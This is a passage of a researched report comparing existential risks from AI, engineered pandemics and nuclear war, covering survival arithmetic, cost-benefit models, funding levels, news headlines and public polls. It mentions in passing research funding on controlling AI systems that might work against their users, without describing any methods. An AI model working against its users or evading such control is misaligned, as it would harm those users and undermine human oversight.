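(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose three risks have probabilities of 10 percent, 3 percent and 0.1 percent, which are close to Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.999, or 87.2 percent. Removing the 3 percent risk would raise it to 89.9 percent, a gain of 2.7 points. If the first risk were 50 percent, removing the 3 percent risk would add only 1.5 points, because half the time the first risk would kill the people the policy had saved.

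Somebody who studied pandemics alone would put the benefit at 3 points in both cases, which is slightly too high in the first and twice the true figure in the second. The formula also gives specialists a reason to care about each other's success, since every reduction in the risk from AI makes work on pandemics more valuable, and vice versa.

This effect most increases the value of reducing the largest risk. If one risk is 50 percent and another is 3 percent, lowering the first by one percentage point adds 0.97 points to the chance of survival, and lowering the second by one point adds 0.50. If the first risk is 10 percent instead, the gains are 0.97 and 0.90. Correcting the budget rule for this would raise AI's share on Ord's figures from about 75 to 76 percent, a change far smaller than the uncertainty in those figures.

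In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) compared how 2,072 participants divided resources among a set of risks with the division that gives the best chance of surviving them all. They found that people responded sensibly to how much a risk would fall with more investment, but were too conservative and gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 10 and 50 percent. Raising the first to 20 percent gives a 10 percent chance of surviving both (0.2 × 0.5), while raising the second to 80 percent gives only 8 percent (0.1 × 0.8). Real estimates put the chance of each disaster at 10 percent or less, and at those levels the mistake reduces the overall chance of survival much less.

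Independence is a shakier assumption, as the overlap between AI and engineered diseases shows. Some precautions also work against several dangers at once. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, stopping it from becoming global, and making sure that some people survive if it does. A way to feed people without sunlight, for instance, belongs in the third layer and would help after a nuclear war or a large eruption. A measure that removed a tenth of each of the experts' three risks would lower them by about 0.46 points in total, compared with 0.3 points for one that removed a tenth of the AI risk alone. A reviewer who looked only at nuclear war would count just 0.055 points of that reduction and might well reject the broader measure.

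### When every project passes the test and the set fails

Economists usually recommend a project if its benefit exceeds its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this test can go wrong when a society faces several large catastrophes, even if it gives the right answer for each one considered alone. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that the society would permanently give up to avert it, and the cost as the permanent tax on consumption needed to pay for this.

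In their simplest example, two identical disasters are certain to happen unless averted, and each would halve future consumption. Society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to avert either one, and averting one costs 35 percent, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once society has averted one disaster, averting the other is worth only 33 percent, which is less than it costs. The best choice is therefore to avert exactly one, although averting both is still better than averting neither.

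Averting one disaster becomes less valuable once another has been averted, because people feel a loss more keenly when they are poor. People facing two disasters can expect to be very poor, so protecting what little they will have is worth a great deal. If one disaster is averted, they can expect to be richer, and the other would hurt them less.

Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that "benefits add, costs multiply". Let *B* be the proportional gain in welfare from averting a catastrophe, and *K* the proportional loss of welfare from paying for it. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

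(1 + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + …) ÷ [(1 + *K*₁) × (1 + *K*₂) × …]

Suppose one project has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The first is the best single project, with a score of 1.33. All three together score 1.37, but the other two together score 1.41, so a government that started with the best single project and then added the others in order would never find the best set.

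Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real dangers, using numbers they call largely illustrative. In the table, cost and worth are shares of consumption. Risk aversion measures how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Worth, lower risk aversion | Avert it? | Worth, higher risk aversion | Avert it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
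| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Each of the seven projects is worth more than it costs, but society should not carry out all of them in either case. Martin and Pindyck found that averting all seven catastrophes is best only if people are neither very averse to risk nor very impatient. Averting a climate catastrophe changes from "no" to "yes" when people are more averse to risk, because they care more about the worst outcomes, and a climate catastrophe is rare but enormous in this model.

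Martin and Pindyck's list of catastrophes doesn't include AI or any event that ends in extinction. This omission matters because dealing with one catastrophe makes the others less worth averting in their model, but more worth averting in the survival formula. The effects differ because people who lose half their income still have something to protect, while extinction leaves no one to benefit from averting other risks. Both models support considering the risks together, but they differ on whether progress on one risk strengthens or weakens the case for working on the next.

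Many real dangers both kill people and reduce the survivors' consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) extended the analysis to disasters that kill part of the population but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They estimated that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption to eliminate major pandemics, and that the threat of economic disasters accounts for a good part of that figure.

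The correction matters most for projects that barely pass the ordinary test. If society has already averted a catastrophe that it would have given up 40 percent of its consumption to avoid, the formula requires the next project's benefit, measured in welfare, to be about 1.7 times its cost. A project with a benefit fifty times its cost would still pass easily.

### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much would be worth spending on the risk from AI alone. He notes that American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. If the danger comes within the next twenty years, spending 5 percent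 of GDP every year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

Jones's full model has these baseline assumptions:

- Without any precautions, there is a one-off 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone at the end of the next ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be removed.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.
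- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, or over $13,000 a year for each American. This would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Giving weight to a future population as large as the present one would raise the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP. If only a fifth of the risk were removable, the best level of spending would fall to 5.9 percent.

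Jones then ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65 percent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent.

Those zeros matter because some well-known estimates of the risk lead to one. Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, the best level of spending is zero when the risk for the decade is below about 0.24 percent. Ord's 10 percent over a century, spread evenly, equals Jones's 1 percent a decade and so supports spending 15.8 percent of GDP. The experts' 3 percent by 2100 is slightly under 0.4 percent a decade and supports about 5 percent of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 0.05 percent a decade and supports no spending. The choice of estimate greatly changes how much spending on AI safety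 is justified, though it barely affects AI's place in the budget rule.

The risk may not be spread evenly over time, however. If nearly all the danger comes in the decade when AI first surpasses people, the superforecasters' entire 0.38 percent risk falls in that decade, and spending about 5 percent of GDP would be worthwhile then. Jones also assumes that each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, so no first steps are especially cheap. If some are, as Cotton-Barratt's reasoning suggests, a modest budget would be worthwhile even when the risk is low.

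The effectiveness figure is the least certain part of the estimate. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk or almost none of it, and for many years there would be too few trained researchers to spend that much money well. Jones compares the estimate with the response to COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people, but concedes that 4 percent was not clearly the right amount. The comparison does show that a rich country can give up that much in an emergency.

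### The argument from joint neglect

People who work on these risks often compare them as if they were competing for one fixed pot of money. According to the argument from joint neglect, which has four steps, this is the wrong comparison.

1. AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war could each kill a large part of humanity, and the combined chance is too high to ignore.
2. For each of them, another dollar would do more good than it does in its present use elsewhere in the economy.
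3. Money for one of them can come from the rest of the economy, and need not come from the other two.
4. So the world spends too little on the whole group, and a debate about which risk deserves the most hides the larger mistake, which is the size of the total.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley support the second premise. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without relying on the enormous value of the far future. They also think democratic governments couldn't rely on that value, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

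Even if total spending is too small, a bad split could be the larger mistake. Suppose the world spends equal amounts on the three risks, the experts' probabilities are right, and each doubling of spending on a risk reduces it by a tenth. Dividing the same money ideally would cut the combined risk by about 0.15 percentage points. Doubling the total without changing the split would cut it by 0.46 points, so in this example the total matters more.

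Now suppose that AI gets 1 percent of the money, engineered pandemics 9 percent and nuclear war 90 percent. Moving to the ideal shares would achieve as much as multiplying the whole budget by fifteen. These percentages are invented, but they show that ranking the risks is a waste of time only if the present division of spending is roughly right.

The most obvious objection to the third premise is that budgets are limited. A foundation with $50 million can't draw on the rest of the economy, so whatever it gives to AI reduces what it can give to pandemics, and it is right to rank the risks. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes one person, who can focus on only a problem or two, from a large group, which should usually spread its effort across several. The argument from joint neglect is meant for governments, which can raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending.

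Governments can expand budgets more easily than the time ministers have to read briefings and negotiate treaties. If AI and nuclear arms control need the same few officials, the two compete for their time, and somebody has to choose which goes first. Measures that cover several risks reduce this competition, as when Congress passed a law asking for a single assessment of six dangers. But a treaty on nuclear weapons and a rule for training AI models will each need its own negotiators.

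The second premise may fail if a risk is hard to reduce. *A critique of The Precipice* accepts that the value of removing two existential risks depends mainly on their probabilities, but faults Ord for not dealing properly with how hard they are to reduce. The premise is strongest for pandemics, where better air filtering, surveillance and vaccines would help against diseases that people already know how to fight. It is weaker for AI, where the most useful spending may for now be on finding out what works.

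Martin and Pindyck's result is an objection to the whole argument, because it shows that a society can be right not to avert some catastrophes even when averting each one, taken alone, would be worth the cost. The objection is strongest against very large programmes. If Jones's figure of 15.8 percent of GDP is right for AI, it would be a mistake to calculate similar figures separately for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change and add them all together. But a country with a small budget for each of these risks could multiply it several times over and still spend far less than the amounts at which averting one catastrophe makes averting another no longer worthwhile.

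### Thorstad's objection

All of this assumes that reducing existential risk is extremely valuable. Some philosophers go further and call it astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease, because extinction would destroy a vast future. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* that this claim is hard to reconcile with the belief that the risks are high. According to Harris's *Summary*, Thorstad concludes that if the risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so.

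Suppose, for simplicity, that each century of human life is equally valuable and the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If that risk is one in six, surviving this century is worth only about six centuries of human life on average, because a later disaster would probably end humanity fairly soon. If the risk is 1 percent, survival is worth about a hundred centuries. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth about six years of human life in the first case and a full century in the second. Eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth exactly one century in both cases, which is a large benefit but not an astronomical one.

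The survival formula also applies to risks in later centuries. Just as saving people from a pandemic is worth less if AI is likely to kill them anyway, saving humanity from AI is worth less if something else is likely to destroy it in the next century.

In *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023), the philosopher Thorstad argues that people who think reducing existential risk is very important should stop trying to convince others that the risks are already high, because doing so weakens their own case. Thorstad doesn't dismiss the dangers, and calls for "balanced and moderate approaches" that avoid panic and exaggeration.

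The main reply is that the risk need not stay high. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", with the technology to destroy itself but not yet the wealth or institutions to stay safe. If the risk were one in six this century and only 0.1 percent in each century afterwards, surviving this century would be worth a thousand centuries, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth ten. The arithmetic is right, but the reply depends on the risk falling very far and staying low for a very long time. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that richer societies would spend more on safety, which is a reason to expect some decline, though not obviously one so steep or so permanent. A well-behaved superintelligence might bring about such a decline, but then the value of reducing risk from AI would depend partly on an optimistic prediction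 about AI.

A second reply is to drop the astronomical claim and count only people alive now. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to this version, because extinction would kill everyone alive however long humanity would otherwise have lasted. A higher risk then strengthens the case for action. In Jones's model, which gives no weight to future generations, the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of GDP when the risk is 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent when it is 1 percent, and 23.2 percent when it is 2 percent. Campaigners who talk about the lives of their audience and their audience's children can therefore call the danger high without weakening their argument, but they can no longer claim that nothing else compares with it.

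## How much money and news coverage does each risk receive?

Private donors expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, around forty times what they give to reducing the danger of nuclear war. Governments spend more on nuclear forces, disease control and energy than on AI safety, though only part of that money makes a catastrophe less likely. Most headlines in a small sample about the Lancet Commission's 17 threats focused on human extinction or its two possible causes, AI and nuclear war.

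### What the spending figures count

The fullest list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders of AI safety, including Manifund itself, a platform for charitable grants. The newest figures for biosecurity (protection against dangerous diseases) come from a single large donor, Coefficient Giving, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The nuclear figures are older and come from Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), which used a database kept by an association of peace and security funders. For climate change, the ClimateWorks Foundation has estimated how much donors worldwide give to cutting emissions.

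| Risk | Philanthropy | What it counts | Government | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $566m in 2025, about $1.85bn expected in 2026 | 13 funders, with some money counted twice | Over £27m in total | One British-led research fund, partly private |
| Pandemics | $65m in 2025, over $150m by September 2026 | Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants only | No figure | |
| Nuclear war | About $47m a year up to 2020, about $42m expected after 2023 | All private giving on nuclear issues | $63.4bn a year | United States only, mostly for the weapons themselves |
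| Climate change | About $9bn to $16bn in 2023 | Giving to cut emissions | No figure | |

These figures are less comparable than a table makes them look. The AI total for 2026 is mostly promises, many of which run for several years. For example, Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users. The total also includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. But the bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be a lot.

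The $63.4 billion for nuclear weapons is a bad measure of effort against nuclear war. Supporters of deterrence would say that some of it prevents war, while supporters of disarmament would say that it funds the weapons that create the danger. Neither group would equate a new missile silo with a grant for arms control research. Health budgets raise a milder version of this problem, since hospitals and vaccine factories help in a pandemic even if nobody built them for that purpose. Much climate spending also buys electricity and transport that people would have needed anyway.

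### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had supported nuclear security work since the 1980s. Between 2014 and 2020 it gave about $15 million a year, nearly a third of all private funding in the field. In 2021 it announced that it would stop funding this work.

The MacArthur Foundation ended its nuclear security funding gradually, with a last round of "capstone" grants. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that 28 organisations received $21.3 million of this money, some to challenge the theory of deterrence and others to study how nuclear and climate risks affect each other. Another 14 grants followed. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges capstone's final grantees*, the round came to more than $30 million between 2020 and 2023, after which the foundation would stop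 funding this work.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to start giving about $10 million a year to nuclear work, so Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023. Yet Toma also had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. Both predictions could be right, because MacArthur made large, multi-year grants that groups could spend as they chose, and some of its grantees had few other major backers. A new donor with the same budget but different priorities might not fund them. Still, Toma has spent a career in this field and was asking new funders to enter it, so the prediction of lost expertise deserves somewhat less weight.

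Annual philanthropic funding for nuclear issues had already been falling. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question written for forecasters, gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. Some of the drop may not be real, because funders often report their grants late and such databases therefore tend to understate the most recent years.

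Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* describes nuclear groups as the hardest hit by the MacArthur Foundation's programme closures, because few other donors fund them and the war in Ukraine had made the subject urgent. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the wind-down disruptive.

Funding has recovered modestly since. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) describes a joint fund led by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the field's largest remaining private donor. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview Philanthropy's nuclear programme, hoped that people would look back on this as the moment the field revived. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the first round drew nearly 500 applications and gave out $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million that the promising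 proposals requested. The funders held a second round in 2026.

### AI safety money multiplies

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The Carnegie Corporation of New York has awarded just over $160 million for nuclear security through more than 600 grants over four decades, before adjusting for inflation.

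Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and they expect other donors to bring in a lot of new money that existing organisations are too small to use well. It has therefore reduced its vetting. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first discussing the idea with its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. If the danger is close, a slow grant may come too late to be useful, but 12 days is little time to find out what could go wrong with a grant of that size.

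The field still depends heavily on a few people. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total expected for 2026, and its money comes mainly from the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* of July 2026, an earlier edition of Manifund's list, said that nearly all the large donors had been in the field for years and that AI's growing fame had not yet brought in many new ones. There are now some newcomers, including Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who promised €50 million in September, to be spent over three to seven years.

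Increased funding for AI risk has not obviously come at the expense of biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's spending on biosecurity grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, and it was also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. But this is one donor in an unusually rich period, and a foundation with a fixed budget would have had to choose between causes.

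Governments started funding AI safety later. In 2023 the United Kingdom put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that in November became its AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed body of its kind. The United States created an institute within its national standards agency, and Congress provided $10 million for it in 2024. Both institutes test advanced models and develop ways to measure the models' capabilities. In 2025 both dropped the word "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

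By 2026 governments were also paying outside researchers. The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the contributors, so AI companies are helping to fund research on how to monitor their own models. In the United States, the AI Forge programme offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on understanding and controlling AI. These sums are small compared with private giving, and smaller still compared with government spending on nuclear forces.

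### Nineteen headlines about one report

Coverage of the Lancet report gives a cleaner comparison of how editors choose than a count of all news stories would, because every journalist who covered the report had the same 17 threats to pick from. A count of every news story about nuclear war would mostly reflect whether a war was under way. Counts of papers can mislead too, because the result depends on the search terms, as it did in Jehn and colleagues' count.

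The sample is 19 articles in seven languages, published between 10 and 20 October 2026. Eleven came from news searches that did not mention AI or nuclear war. The other eight came from searches that did, or from direct leads, so they were more likely to have those words in the headline. The second column of the table is therefore the fairer test.

| What the headline did | All 19 | The 11 from neutral searches |
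|---|---|---|
| Named AI, nuclear war or both as the danger | 8 | 1 |
| Raised extinction or the end of the world without naming a cause | 6 | 5 |
| Presented the 17 threats as a group | 3 | 3 |
| Put one of the other 15 threats first | 1 | 1 |
| Something else | 1 | 1 |

Fourteen of the 19 headlines singled out extinction or its possible causes, as did 6 of the 11 from neutral searches. Only one headline began with any of the other 15 threats. *Ожирение, ИИ и ядерный конфликт* (2026), from the Russian online newspaper Век, put obesity first, but AI and nuclear conflict came immediately after it.

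The remaining headline, from Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam newspaper in Kerala, said the next global health disaster would not come from a pandemic, and the article's summary began with air pollution and climate change. One of the group headlines, Euronews' *Грядет апокалипсис?* (2026), is borderline because it asks whether the apocalypse is coming before it mentions the 17 threats. Counting it as an extinction headline would raise the totals to 15 of 19 and 7 of 11.

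Several of the most common headlines didn't name the threats, perhaps to get clicks. IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026) mentions two with "extinction potential" but names them only in the article itself. Headlines in the medical press were drier. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Konsortium warnt vor 17 Gesundheitsbedrohungen mit größtem Katastrophenpotenzial* (2026), written for German doctors, just announces 17 health threats.

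Headlines sometimes left out nuclear war. Euronews' *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) names both dangers on the page, but its shorter title for social media mentions only AI. The worst distortion was on a financial website. *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (McIntyre, 2026) introduces all 17 threats, including high blood pressure, as things that could end humanity. Despite its headline, the article then states that climate change, armed conflict and pandemics top the list.

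The articles are also not independent of each other. bdnews24.com's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) took its account from The Guardian, and the same outlet also supplied a Bengali article in the sample. If one influential newspaper leads with extinction, many others will follow without reassessing the 17 threats.

The Commission estimated that obesity accounts for more avoidable harm than AI and nuclear war combined, so the headlines were out of proportion to that estimate. But they mostly followed the Commission's pyramid, which put AI and nuclear war at the top. An editor could also reasonably think that readers had already heard about obesity. Nineteen headlines about one report can't show which risk gets the most coverage over a year or what readers took from them.

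### Comparing the money with the risks

The table shows how private money is divided among the three risks that forecasters compared directly, alongside the ideal shares under the simple budget rule, which funds each risk in proportion to its probability. For nuclear risk, the 2025 row uses the older average of $47 million, and the 2026 row uses the $42 million that Toma expected. For biosecurity, both rows count only Coefficient Giving's grants.

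| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money, 2025 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| Private money, 2026 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Ideal share, Ord's estimates | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Ideal share, tournament experts | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Ideal share, superforecasters | 82% | 2% | 16% |

AI's share of private money is now higher than the rule recommends under any of the three sets of estimates. After a few years of fast growth, the most worrying risk on these lists has apparently become the best-funded one, at least among donors. Whether AI safety is still neglected therefore depends on what it is compared with.

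The rule applies to all spending worldwide, but the table leaves out governments. Suppose they spend an illustrative $4 billion a year on measures that actually reduce nuclear risk, such as inspections, hotlines and safer storage. That is small beside the $63.4 billion for American nuclear forces, but adding it to the private money for 2025 would cut AI's share from 83 percent to 12 percent. Even on the 2026 figures, AI would get only about 31 percent. Under the rule, AI would go from overfunded to badly underfunded, even though no grants had changed. MacArthur's whole yearly contribution would have been well under 1 percent of the total, although private donors can pay for things that governments won't, such as criticism of governments.

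Even complete figures wouldn't answer the harder question of how much additional money could achieve. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and too few people able to find good uses for it. If that's right, more money may achieve little until more people are trained to spend it. The nuclear consortium has the opposite problem, with more than $60 million of promising proposals it hasn't funded. This seems to be a reason to move some money to nuclear work, though it was the funders themselves who called the proposals promising, and Coefficient Giving likewise believes that AI safety has more good projects than people to carry them out.

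Timing could also justify uneven spending across risks. If most of the danger from AI falls in the next ten years, it makes sense to spend heavily on it now and less later, while nuclear weapons will need steady attention for as long as they exist. A donor who expects powerful AI in 2060 should find the 2026 figures much harder to defend. To show that the money is in the wrong place, someone would have to compare the best unfunded nuclear or biosecurity project with the weakest funded AI project and judge which would reduce the danger more.

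## Which threats to humanity does the public fear most?

Nuclear war ranks first in nearly every poll that lists AI with other threats to humanity. Climate change and pandemics usually follow, and AI ranks fifth or lower. Private donors, by contrast, give far more to AI safety than to nuclear risk. AI moved up the British list between 2022 and 2023, but there is little sign that it has risen further since.

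### The same list over time

The polling company YouGov has shown people in Britain and the United States a list of dangers and asked which "are the most likely to cause human extinction". Each person can choose up to three. The table gives the results for AI and the four dangers that usually rank above it.

| | Britain, 2016 | Britain, January 2022 | Britain, 2023 | US, August 2025 | US, September 2025 |
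|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 26% | 25% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | No figure | 5% or less | 17% | 16% | 12% |

The 2016 figures are from YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause of human extinction*, and the January 2022 figures are from the tables in YouGov (2022). The 2023 results are from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,128 adult US citizens, and YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) covers 1,101 surveyed six weeks later.

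In January 2022, AI ranked no higher in Britain than a religious apocalypse, which 5 percent of people chose. About a year later, it tied with the extinction of bees for fifth place. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between, though the poll didn't ask people why they chose AI.

The list changed even faster after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. YouGov found that the share of Britons choosing nuclear war had jumped from 43 to 61 percent, while every other cause stayed about the same. COVID-19 had surprisingly little effect. The share choosing a pandemic was 3 percentage points higher in January 2022, after two years of the disease, than in 2016. Perhaps living through a pandemic had persuaded some people that humanity could survive one.

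In the United States, AI fell from fifth place in August 2025 to seventh in September, behind earthquakes and volcanoes as well as a religious apocalypse. This is weak evidence that fear of AI declined, because the four-point fall is about as large as chance alone could produce in samples of this size, and the September survey had first asked people about God, the Bible and the end of the world.

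Pollsters last asked about this list in September 2025, before the public warnings from AI researchers in September 2026. AI may have overtaken asteroids or pandemics since that poll, but nobody can tell until pollsters repeat the question.

### Concerned or likely, one choice or three

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens about nine possible causes of extinction separately. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66 percent of people, followed by a pandemic at 53 percent, climate change at 52 percent and AI at 46 percent. AI ranked above an act of God, an asteroid, a global inability to have children and an alien invasion.

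The same people also judged how likely each cause was to end humanity. AI dropped to seventh, with 44 percent calling it at least somewhat likely, and an act of God rose to third, with 62 percent, though only 42 percent were concerned about it. People can evidently expect the world to end without dreading it. In YouGov's survey about the Rapture, 46 percent of Americans said the world would end as the Book of Revelation predicts, but about half said that thinking about the end of the world made them neither scared nor excited.

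Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person who is "concerned" about an outcome may think it is probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. In a survey of 2,444 American adults, also from April 2023, it therefore asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72 percent said only a little or not at all.

Rethink Priorities also asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction. Forty-two percent chose nuclear war, 8 percent chose a pandemic and only 4 percent chose AI, which also came below climate change and asteroids. This is compatible with a YouGov poll from the same month, in which 44 percent said AI was likely to wipe out humanity. If everybody ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause and AI second, AI would get 0 percent when people could choose one cause and could get 100 percent when they could choose three.

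Limiting the number of choices can also give a misleading picture of who is worried. In August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats included AI among their three choices, but 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. When asked only about AI, Democrats can look more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. That question isn't specifically about extinction, and opinion may have shifted in the year between the polls. Still, Rethink Priorities noticed something similar in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI, possibly because so few of them named climate change.

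### When people have to think of the threats themselves

A list of threats can remind survey respondents of dangers they would not have thought of. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces and asked what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change came first, at 58 percent, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 percent, pandemics at 37 percent, and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25 percent. Just 9 percent mentioned AI.

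Climate change ranked first partly because of how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "war" separately from nuclear weapons, and "pollution" separately from climate change. When they combined the related categories, war and weapons of mass destruction rose to 75 percent and the environment to 65 percent, which put war back in first place.

In the open survey, 9 percent of people named AI, about half the 17 percent who chose it from YouGov's British list a year earlier. The gap is wider as a share of all answers, because nearly everybody in the open survey gave three answers, while people using YouGov's list chose about two on average. AI made up only 3 percent of the open answers, compared with 8 or 9 percent of the choices from the list, while climate change made up roughly 19 percent in both surveys.

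Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of extinction by AI themselves but find it plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. The American survey slightly supports the second explanation. In it, 9 percent said that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, while the median guess for how many *other* Americans thought so was 13 percent. If people are more honest about others' views than their own, some were hiding their fear, but they could also have guessed wrong.

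Comparable polls from other countries are rare. The Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group that criticised RAND's study, asked Dutch and American respondents an open question about extinction by 2100. About 11 percent of the Dutch and 7 percent of the Americans named AI, according to Rethink Priorities. Those results are close to the British one, but polls from three rich Western countries are weak evidence of opinion in India, China or Nigeria.

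The ranking can reverse when polls ask about broad categories instead of specific threats. In 2022, YouGov asked Britons what kind of cause would be most likely to end humanity, and 51 percent chose an environmental one, such as climate change or an asteroid. Nuclear weapons, which led the itemised list that year, were grouped with AI in the technological category, which fewer people chose.

People are also inconsistent about extinction in general. Early in YouGov's April 2023 poll, before it mentioned any causes, 43 percent said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66 percent said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction in general, but naming a cause seems to have raised the number, as it did in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers.

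Some differences in how a poll asks its questions hardly matter. Earlier in April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about extinction by AI right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this might have frightened people, so in the second poll YouGov put that question after the one about extinction and also asked about the other eight causes. The share concerned about AI was 46 percent both times.

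### Has fear of AI grown?

Americans' general unease about AI grew quickly and then levelled off. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that in 2022, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share rose to 52 percent in 2023, around the time AI jumped up YouGov's British list, and was 52 percent again in June 2026.

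AI reached the top ten in Chapman University's 2026 Survey of American Fears, which ranks everyday fears alongside global ones. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked above climate change.

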